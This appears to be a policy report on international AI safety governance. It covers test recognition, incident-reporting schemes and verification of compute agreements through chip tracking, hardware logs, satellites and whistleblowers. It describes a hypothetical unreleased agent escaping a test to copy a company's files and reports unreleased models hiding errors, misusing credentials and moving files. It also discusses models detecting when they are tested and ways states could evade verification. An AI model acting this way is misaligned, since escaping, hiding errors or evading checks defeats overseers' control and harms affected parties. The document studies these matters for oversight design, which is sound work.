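A shared standard has to fix the questions, the number of attempts, the tools, the budget, the model version and the grading rules. If it fixes them too tightly, the result shows only what the model can do in one set-up, and an attacker can choose a better one. A sensible compromise might be to require one standard run for comparison and another in which testers do whatever they can to get the model to behave dangerously.

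### Accepting another country's result

An institute that relies on a foreign test needs a reason to trust the foreign testers. Laboratories that measure physical quantities compare their instruments by measuring the same reference object, and AI safety institutes could do the same with a reference model. An open-weight model would be convenient because every team can run an identical copy. Each institute would test the model once a year, and any institute whose results were far from the others' would have to explain why. The joint exercises already come close to this.

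Once countries accept each other's test results, a developer may take its model to the institute with the easiest test or the fewest staff. Members could prevent this by assigning models to institutes themselves, or by letting any member repeat a test if it doubts the result.

Mutual recognition also removes a safeguard that critics of duplicate testing overlook, which is the chance that a second test catches what the first missed. If a test has a 70% chance of detecting a dangerous ability that is present, one test misses it 30% of the time, but two independent tests both miss it only 9% of the time. If Japan and the EU simply accept a British result, they save the money a second test would take, but they also accept any mistake in the first. For routine measurements, the saving is probably worth it. For the most dangerous abilities, governments would do better to agree on the method and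 still pay for a second test by a different team.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 21 September 2026, before Sam Altman's briefing to the UN Security Council, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The paper calls for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols, for a mechanism that makes national and international standards fit together, and for the United States to lead the effort. The standards would cover frontier models, and recursive self-improvement in particular. OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is "not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

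According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), the plan gives three reasons for acting together: national rules on tests and reports are diverging, countries acting separately find it hard to act collectively, and few have the expertise to assess frontier development. The safety institutes would therefore develop common ways to measure abilities, risks and safeguards, and write rules for human oversight of automated research, with triggers for immediate review. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* adds that incident reports would have common severity levels and reporting thresholds.

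Governments would decide whether to put any of this into their own law. OpenAI specifies that the standards would not amount to licensing, mandatory review before release or approval of models. This makes the plan easier for Washington to accept, and so does its appeal to national interest. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* quotes the claim that the United States is "well positioned to lead" and the warning that a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system" could otherwise take hold. Beijing may find American leadership the least attractive part. (Altman had already suggested a US-led international forum in July, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported.)

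OpenAI wants stronger rules nationally than internationally. Twelve days earlier, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), had called for mandatory national safety rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The international plan would help governments recognize when a model has reached such a point, but would not give anyone the power to order development to stop.

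### A yardstick for progress

OpenAI gave details of part of the plan on 30 November. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed capability thresholds. The first threshold would concern whether developers can still reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity combined with other tests.

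Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

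Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that usually improves smoothly as models get larger, and measuring it requires no judgement about what counts as hacking. But developers split text into tokens differently, so their models' scores are not directly comparable. Suppose one model divides a passage into 100 tokens and gives each a probability of 1/16, while another divides it into 200 tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. Their perplexities are 16 and 4, so the second looks far better, even though both give the whole passage the same probability, because (1/16)¹⁰⁰ equals (1/4)²⁰⁰. Developers could correct for this by calculating the score per character. They would also have to agree on a secret text that none of the models had seen in training.

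OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The second weakness seems more serious for oversight, since much of what makes a model dangerous as an agent comes from reasoning and tools. Outsiders also cannot check the figures OpenAI published for its own models. An overseer might use perplexity to judge roughly when to look more closely at a model, but would still need direct tests to find out what the model can do.

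### A standards body run by the companies

The companies may set common standards before governments do. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would turn the companies' safety promises into testable criteria, but the three had not decided whether it would do the testing itself, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*.

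Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for American brokers and inspects them. American law requires most brokers to join that body, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI body would be weaker at first, with voluntary membership and no federal supervision, so a member that disliked a finding could leave.

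The standards body would have money and expertise that the American government's own institute may lack. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the funding. It also quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, who has accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Foreign governments have reason to share his complaint about who writes the rules. They could still use the body's test methods, provided it publishes them and their own institutes check them.

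### What companies say about themselves

Since February 2025, developers have also had a common form for describing their precautions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs this form for the G7, whose Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The form, the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, turns these actions into questions on topics such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. Organisations answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first round produced 25 reports, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

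Version 2.0 followed in June 2026. The OECD (2026) describes it as a streamlined form that smaller companies can manage more easily. Organisations may report at any time and are invited to update their answers every year. The next review will use reports submitted by 1 September.

Because the format is the same, a regulator in a country without an AI safety institute can at least see what a developer claims to do, but the claims are hard to compare. Asked how it identifies risks, OpenAI wrote in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it "conducts a holistic assessment" before deployment. Another company could write the same sentence about much weaker work. The OECD lists the participants, but CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* points out that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. A simpler form will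 probably bring in more companies, but it won't make their answers more reliable. More reliable answers would require a form that asks for figures an auditor could check, such as how many hours outside testers spent with a model before its release.

### One incident report, from discovery to publication

Common incident reports would fill a larger gap, because national laws leave much testing and internal use uncovered. In the earlier example, an unreleased agent escapes from a test on 1 March 2027 and copies files from a German manufacturer. Suppose the developer's monitoring raises an alarm the next day, and Germany and the United States have agreed on a common report. No such agreement exists, but its deadlines could follow those in the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, which requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month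 later.

| Deadline | The developer reports | To | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | That an agent got in, which server it reached, whether it still has access, whom to call | The manufacturer and one named office in each country | The incident itself, from the public |
| 5 March | How it got in, which files it copied, a severity level, other possible victims | The same, plus the maker of any faulty software | The security flaw, until the maker has fixed it |
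| About 1 April | The cause, the safeguards in force, similar attempts, what the developer has changed | Both countries' AI safety institutes | Model weights, training methods, personal data in the logs |
| Once the flaw is fixed | A short summary in the common format | The public | The manufacturer's name, if it wishes |

When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI spent about 29 days checking the facts before it wrote to Australia. A deadline that starts only when a company has confirmed everything would have allowed this delay, so it should start when the company has good reason to suspect a breach. The first notice can then be brief, and the company can correct it later.

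The manufacturer needs to know quickly which server to disconnect, but it doesn't need the model's weights or training methods. A rival developer would benefit from the final report's explanation of how the test environment failed, and the institutes could pass on that lesson without the details. If the report also becomes evidence for a fine, the developer's lawyers will want it as vague as possible. Aviation authorities often reduce this problem by limiting penalties for people who promptly report honest mistakes. An AI agreement could do the same while keeping penalties for concealment.

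OpenAI has proposed part of this itself. Lehane wants the law to require prompt written notice to affected parties when a model under development or evaluation gets around another organisation's security controls and "materially" accesses, alters or destroys what they protect. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that OpenAI had just had incidents of this kind. The proposal would cover the German case, which the existing AI laws seem to miss. But a company could claim that the Medicare agent did not "materially" access anything, because it saw only aggregate statistics and file names.

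### Counting different things

A common form does not help much if countries disagree about when to fill it in. The table sorts four hypothetical events under two existing reporting schemes, OpenAI's proposed notice and the OECD's terms. The OECD calls an event an "incident" if it has caused harm and a "hazard" if it plausibly could.

| Event | California | EU code | OpenAI's proposed notice | OECD terms |
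|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased agent copies a company's files during a test | No | No | Yes | Incident |
| A customer's agent, using a released model, causes a serious breach without injuries | No | Yes | No | Incident |
| An unreleased agent tries to enter a hospital's network and fails | No | No | No | Hazard |
| An unreleased model hides its errors from researchers | Probably not | No | No | Perhaps a hazard |

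The same events produce totals of zero, one, one, and two incidents with one or two hazards. Judged by these totals alone, California would seem the safest place. Even matching totals can mislead, because the EU's code and OpenAI's notice each yield one report, but about different events.

The last event in the table resembles a real one. In September, OpenAI disclosed six cases in which unreleased models misbehaved, including by hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). Such cases may cause no harm, but they can reveal a fault before it causes harm. For this reason, Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that reporting should begin below the EU's threshold for a "serious incident". A common scheme could collect minor cases yearly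 and keep the urgent deadlines for intrusions and physical harm.

Even when developers use the same definition of an incident, their counts are hard to compare without knowing how many runs they cover. If one developer reports 40 incidents in 200 million agent runs and another reports 4 in 5 million, the second has a tenth of the incidents but four times the rate. The second developer may also have looked less carefully for incidents. A useful report would therefore include the number of runs and the share that the developer monitored. News reports are a poor substitute. The OECD's secretary-general said that AI incidents and hazards reported in the media rose from 92 to 324 a month between 2022 and 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, but wider use of AI and greater interest from journalists would both raise that number even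 if AI were no more dangerous.

### Missed abilities and withdrawn access

Testers may miss an ability because they lack the right tool or give up too early, and users may find a better way to draw it out a month after release. Countries that accept another country's test result should therefore give it an expiry date and repeat the test when the model gets new tools or wider access.

Common tests could make it easier for a model to detect when it is being tested. If ten countries use the same format and discuss it in public, later models will be trained on those discussions. Institutes can vary the tasks, make them look like ordinary work and compare the results with logs from real use, but each variation makes scores a little harder to compare. It is probably better to accept less comparable scores than to use a test that a model can detect.

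Institutes also need access to models, and they mostly depend on developers to grant it. The American institute cannot legally compel a developer to submit a model, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. A company that dislikes a finding can give the testers less time or fewer tools on the next model, or end the arrangement, which gives institutes a reason to be lenient. Any institute can test open-weight models, including Chinese ones, without permission, but only once the weights are public.

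OpenAI's June blueprint for American law would deal with half of this problem. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, it would make evaluation by the American institute mandatory for the most capable models, but the institute could only recommend changes, not block a release. He finds it unclear what should happen if the evaluation suggests that a model is too dangerous to deploy. If the developer released the model anyway, other countries could at least restrict it in their own markets, provided the American institute was free to share its finding with them.

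## Checking that others keep an agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit what their developers train, each would worry about models the other had never submitted for testing. Most verification proposals therefore start with AI chips, which are much harder to hide than a model.

The idea goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Two long reports from 2025 develop it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe the methods and their weaknesses in detail in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Harack, Trager and colleagues ask which kinds of agreement states could check in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

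### One rule and its arithmetic

Two states might agree that neither will allow a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations without first telling the other. This agreement permits larger runs, so a state breaks it only by failing to disclose one beforehand.

To see how large a site the cheat would need, assume it uses Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip that researchers still use as a unit of measurement. Shavit puts its speed at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips lose time waiting for data from each other, so assume they average 40% of that speed. One chip then performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400), so reaching 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts, and the power figures below use that estimate.

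| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 200 MW | 14 days | 1.4 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 289 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 8 years |

A model that takes eight years to train will be obsolete before it is ready. If a secret training run is only worthwhile when it finishes within a year, the smallest site inspectors need to find has about 8,000 chips. If the chips ran at full speed, 3,200 would be enough, and chips three times as fast would cut either number by two thirds.

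The choice of threshold matters more than any of these assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. Under the same one-year assumption, inspectors would have to find sites of about 79,000 chips for the loosest limit and about 79 chips for the strictest.

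### What each state would declare

Each state would begin by listing its large data centres, the chips in them and the large jobs those chips had run. Baker and colleagues divide the checking into four tasks, which for the sample rule would be:

- Confirm that each declared run took place as described. A state might declare half the operations it really used.
- Confirm that the run, as described, kept to the rule. Here that means adding up the operations and looking for the notice.
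- Confirm that the declared chips did no other large job.
- Confirm that there are no undeclared chips in quantities that matter.

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden sites, a sensible cheat builds a hidden site and faces about a 30% chance of detection. In the earlier example of a rival that signs and cheats, the rival gained by cheating whenever the chance of detection was below one half, so thorough inspections of known sites would not deter it.

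Unlike most national AI laws, checks on chips can cover testing and internal use, because the chips are running whether or not a product is on the market.

### Chip supply records

Shavit proposes confirming the number of chips with a directory that tracks each one from the factory to its owner and records every resale. This is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training in 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at these factories.

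The harder problem is the chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million of which it could trace to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Those million chips almost certainly have many owners, but a hidden site with 8,000 chips would need less than 1% of them.

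American export controls already require some tracking. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses video inspections of data centres, checks on whether a buyer's declared use fits its line of business, and audits of how much computing cloud companies provide to each customer. It classes the first two as relatively established and the audits as new, and suggests using export controls to try out methods for later agreements. Such trials would test the technology better than they would test countries' political willingness to be inspected. Foreign buyers accept checks to get the chips, but an agreement between equals would also let Chinese inspectors check American data centres.

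### Inspections and the records chips keep

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, check their serial numbers against the directory and look for signs of tampering. However, they cannot see what the chips have been computing, because permitted and forbidden training runs use the same equipment. Shavit proposes that the chips keep records of their computations.

At random moments, the chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model held in the chip's memory and calculate a hash, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing its contents. The owner would keep the copy, and inspectors could later see the hash. If they picked that chip, the owner would have to produce data that match the hash and show which training run they came from. Because the moments are random, the owner could not swap in an innocent model just before each copy.

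Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a state owns a million chips and is using 29,000 of them for a secret run. The run has already passed the threshold and continues for another month. If each chip makes a record every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in the run will hold at least one incriminating record by the end of that month. A chip picked at random then has a 2.8% chance of exposing the run, and a sample of 83 chips has a 90% chance of including at least one such chip.

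Worldwide monitoring would take more people. Shavit imagines ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and inspectors who want a 90% chance of catching any run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days. They would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips each, this would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Catching runs of 10²⁶ operations would take about 23 inspectors.

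These numbers assume that the directory is complete and the records have not been falsified. Baker and colleagues doubt the second assumption, at least for current chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of an Intel component certified to a high security standard, and a government could put far more effort into an attack. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each state would also have to trust chips from the other's companies.

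Separate devices could keep the records instead. Some would copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and others would measure power use, to check whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did. Companies could fit at least some of these devices to existing data centres. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install such devices within several months of focused work, compared with several years for new features inside chips. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic, because the most thorough data taps would require redesigning networking equipment, and precise measurement could require a device for every chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic only where a data centre connects to the outside world, which should need far fewer devices.

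Measurements from outside the chip are also imprecise, which matters most at the largest sites. If power readings at a site with 200,000 chips are accurate to within 5%, the work of 10,000 chips could fall within the margin of error. That many chips could cross the threshold in 289 days.

### Re-running part of a training run

A developer might declare a training run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, and show inspectors a model that matches the hashes. The inspectors still need to know that the training happened as described. Under Shavit's plan, the developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The inspectors choose some of these intervals at random and repeat the training steps from the saved copy at the start of each. The result should be nearly the same as the next saved copy.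 The match is never exact because small hardware errors make even identical runs diverge.

Checking a sample of intervals takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. If the transcript has 1,000 intervals and the developer has faked a tenth of them, checking 30 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one fake. Those 30 intervals are 3% of the run, and 1,000 chips could repeat them in about 70 days. The calculation assumes that a faked interval always fails the check, but researchers have already fooled early versions of the method. Shavit leaves a provably secure version as an open problem. One advantage for inspectors is that the developer has to commit to its transcript before it knows which tests they will use.

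A developer could also report one long run as several short ones. Shavit would require every run to start from random values that inspectors can confirm, so that they could detect a run that continues an earlier one. He would also have developers commit to their training data in advance, but he sees no obvious way to do this for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

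### Undeclared sites

States can look for hidden data centres from space without asking permission, and the most useful sign is cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

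The estimate of what satellites can find comes from a program that classifies images of buildings. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. This is one study with a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. If the estimate is about right, the 8,000-chip site in the example is slightly too small for satellites to find reliably.

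Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centres, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw nearly the same power day and night. The utility also has to share its records, which a government hiding a site would presumably forbid. The estimates above are all for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried might conceal a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger one would be difficult.

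### Staff who report

A secret project also needs the people working on it to keep quiet. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, not counting the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, what their employer has declared. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, so that nobody has to risk contacting them. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could also encourage employees to report violations.

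If each of 100 people on a secret run had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 63%. With 20 people it would be 18%. A government can choose loyal staff and watch them, so the real chances could be much lower. The chance of a report will also fall as AI takes over more of the engineering and secret projects need fewer people.

These employees could be charged with espionage for telling a foreign inspector about a government project. Both states would have to make such reports legal, and employees would have to believe that this protection would last. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies will look for violations whatever the agreement allows, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies.

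| Method | What it shows | Readiness | Secrets it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | Who owns how many chips | Partly in use for export controls | Sales and customers | Untraced older chips; how owners use them |
| Satellite and power data | Large sites | Available now; power records need cooperation | Few | Small or disguised sites; what the chips do |
| Inspection | Whether the chips match the list | Possible soon, given consent | Site layout and equipment | Past computing, without other records |
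| Records kept by hardware | What the chips ran | Needs development and security testing | Models and data, if badly protected | Chips outside the system; tampering |
| Re-running | Whether a declared run is genuine | Works in research, but not yet secure | Models, data and methods, if badly protected | Good fakes; undeclared runs |
| Protected reporting | Potentially any violation | Soonest, given legal protection | Whatever staff disclose | Small, loyal teams |

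Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap data, devices that measure power and similar signals, whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images as a supplement. Each of the six layers could cover all four tasks if it worked as intended. The layers can also protect each other, since a state that wanted to corrupt the chips' records would need engineers to do it, and one of those engineers might reveal it.

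### Inspecting without learning too much

Some of the evidence is extremely valuable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative remarks that a checking scheme might be fine for road traffic statistics but unworkable for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. A frontier model's weights are like the formula, because an inspector who copied them would have the model without paying to train it. But if a developer shows too little, inspectors can't tell whether it is keeping the agreement.

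Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both states in an agreement build, inspect and guard. Suppose a Chinese developer has to prove that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations. During the run, its own data centre produces hashes of the training records. The developer later sends the full records, encrypted, to the neutral site, where computers confirm that they match the hashes, re-run some intervals, add up the operations and release only a result, such as "below the threshold". This process keeps the weights hidden from the American inspectors and the inspectors' secret tests hidden from the developer.

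Both sides have to trust the building and everything in it. The inspected state would search people on the way out and limit how much data leaves, while the other state would make sure the computers run the agreed tests. Monitoring devices raise the same problem, because a power meter could contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the designs simple, publishing them for both sides to examine, and taking apart a random sample of the devices.

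Even the list of data centres is sensitive, particularly if a rival has considered attacking them, as in the deterrence strategy described earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear bases were. Military data centres would be a harder case, because generals on both sides would probably object to including them, but if they were exempt, one site with 8,000 chips would be enough to get round the rule.

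Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. States can already verify simpler agreements, such as pooling resources for a shared project. If they are right, the United States and China could sign the sample rule now, but would have to rely mainly on supply records, satellites, intelligence and informants for several years. These sources would have a fair chance of revealing a very large secret site, but would reveal little about what a declared site was training.

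Funding for this work has been small so far. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of devices and an expected $2–10 million in 2025 for hardware methods more broadly.

### When compute stops being a good measure

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters of chips and if models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Both conditions are becoming less likely to hold.

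If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds a year (an illustrative rate), a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The smallest site worth finding would shrink from about 8,000 chips to 900, well below what satellites can reliably detect. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to inspect many more companies and harmless projects.

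Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can hold forever. They see verification as a way to watch the newest abilities, so that governments can prepare defences before those abilities spread. Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production. This answer is reasonable if defences can catch up, but less reassuring for a danger like an engineered pathogen, where building the defence may take longer than building the next model.

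The sample rule also ignores the computing done when a model is used. A model trained below the threshold may solve harder problems if it has more time to reason. If 10,000 chips ran such a model for 289 days, they would perform another 10²⁶ operations, none of which would count under the rule. Baker and colleagues extend the checks from training to large-scale use, but a few copies of a dangerous model may need few chips, which is a particular problem with open-weight models. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that many small deployments together may rival a frontier one without any single site being large enough to detect. Its fallback is to govern the chips themselves, which brings back the problems of untraced and insecure hardware.

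Training can also be spread across many sites. If this caused no loss of efficiency, 80 containers with 100 chips each could cross the threshold in a year, and satellites would not identify them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent cheat might disguise that traffic.

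Harack and colleagues assume that scattered training will work almost as well as centralised training, and still think verification is possible if inspectors cover small data centres as well as large ones. Tracking chips from the factory works wherever the chips end up, and a project in 80 places probably needs more people who might report it. These methods are fairly strong for new AI chips, but weaker for the million or so AI chips that nobody has traced and for gaming chips. Harack and colleagues describe the best gaming chips as nearly as capable as specialised ones.

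*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the sceptic Mueller, who goes further and calls AI compute "just distributed computing". He thinks governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. His claim seems too strong while frontier runs still need tens of thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers. But the paper warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade. If Harack and colleagues are right that building the checks would take about five years, a rule like the sample one might be enforceable for only another five.

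## Who joins, and what happens to those who break the rules

An inspector who finds a hidden data centre can report it, but the other parties to the agreement have to punish the state that built it, because there is no world government to do so. They usually do this by withholding something the state values. They also have to give states a reason to join, because the agreement binds only those that sign it.

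### When cheating does not pay

Suppose a state gains *G* by cheating and loses *P* if the others catch it, which happens with probability *d*. Cheating brings no net gain on average when *d* × *P* is at least *G*. In the earlier illustration with a 4% risk of disaster, a state gained 0.2 by racing alone. If the others would catch it one time in four, the penalty has to be at least 0.8, because a quarter of 0.8 is 0.2.

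The gain from racing alone depends on what a government believes about AI. A government that sees no risk of disaster would gain 1. One that accepts the 4% risk but values racing alone at 10 instead of 4 would gain 6.2. The table shows the smallest penalty that would stop each of them.

| What the government believes | Gain from cheating | Penalty if *d* is 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
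| 4% risk, racing alone worth 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| No risk, racing alone worth 4 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 4% risk, racing alone worth 10 | 6.2 | 62 | 24.8 | 12.4 | 6.9 |

In this illustration, each state loses 20 in a disaster. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, a government that expects the larger prize would cheat unless the penalty exceeded that loss, and no trade sanction comes close. Sanctions can strengthen an agreement among governments that already see some sense in it, but they probably can't deter a government from cheating if it believes the winner takes everything.

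Rivals can also punish each other without any organisation. If one state catches the other cheating, it can start racing too. Both then get 0.2 in the next round instead of 3, so a cheat who is caught loses 2.8, and even a one-in-fourteen chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But this only works if there is a next round, and a state that hopes to win outright in the first may not care. The punishment also hurts the punisher as much as the cheat and brings back the risk of disaster for everyone else. Trade restrictions target the cheat more precisely, since they can hurt it badly without restarting the race.

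### What members get

In a club, the main penalty is losing the benefits of membership, so those benefits have to be things that members can withhold, such as chips or easier trade. Safety alone isn't enough, because an agreement that prevents an engineered pandemic also protects the countries that refused to sign.

A club becomes more attractive as its market grows. A country might sell $10 billion of AI products abroad each year and have to spend $1 billion a year to meet the club's rules. If members buy 5% of those exports, exclusion costs the country $500 million a year, so it will stay outside. It breaks even at 10%, and at 60% exclusion costs $6 billion, so it will join. Recruiting members is therefore hardest at the start, and a club probably needs a very large market or an essential supplier among its founders.

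The alternatives available to outsiders matter just as much. If an American model saves a company $10 million a year and the best substitute saves it $8 million, losing the American model costs the company only $2 million a year.

Members also have to impose the penalty, even though their own companies lose sales as a result. If a cheat expects them to impose it only half the time, the penalty in the first example has to double, to 1.6.

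### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, designed a club meant to make punishment the default. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that had put them into law and could enforce them. Members would ban imports of products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

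Companies would answer to their own national regulator. In the paper's example, a certified country would license three things:

- models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's present threshold (the paper expects the number to change over time)
- the firms that train such models
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms.

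If a certified country stops checking its data centres, the organisation withdraws its certificate, and the import and export bans in other members' laws then apply to that country. Each member had to pass those laws to get its own certificate, so nobody has to assemble a coalition for sanctions. Governments usually hope that someone else will punish a cheat, but these bans would apply unless governments organised to stop them.

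Trager and colleagues acknowledge that governments would find it harder to agree on such a strict arrangement at the start, and that if an important market left, others might follow. If the United States lost its certificate, for instance, most of the remaining members would probably give up the rule rather than stop using most of the world's leading models.

The main reason for certifying countries is to protect secrets. International inspectors inside OpenAI or DeepSeek might learn how their models work, whereas a national regulator can keep that knowledge within the country. A small country without expert staff could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. But the plan leaves out military AI and depends heavily on honest national regulators. It would catch a government that neglects its duties more easily than one that hides its own project.

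### Lessons from aircraft and banks

The plan borrows most directly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ban anyone from flying, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of a country that falls short, and China and the EU have related rules. A country whose airlines want to fly to these places therefore has to meet at least some of ICAO's standards.

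Governments can also act on their own. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after a charter flight from there crashed in the Sinai desert. ICAO helps countries that fail its audits. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four countries, including the United States, went there to train staff. An AI organisation would need to offer similar help, since some countries will fail because they lack the skills.

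The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, examines both the content of a country's laws and whether they work in practice. It assesses 11 outcomes and puts countries with weak controls on a "black" or "grey" list. Banks elsewhere tend to be more careful with customers from a listed country, so a listing can hurt the country even without a formal sanction. An AI certificate would need the same test of results, because a government could pass a good law and never enforce it.

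AI is harder to stop at a border than aircraft or payments. An aircraft has to land and a payment has to go through a bank, but a developer can deliver a model over the internet. A customs officer also can't tell which model helped design an imported drug. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, but chips are physical, so the plan's export ban looks more workable than its import ban.

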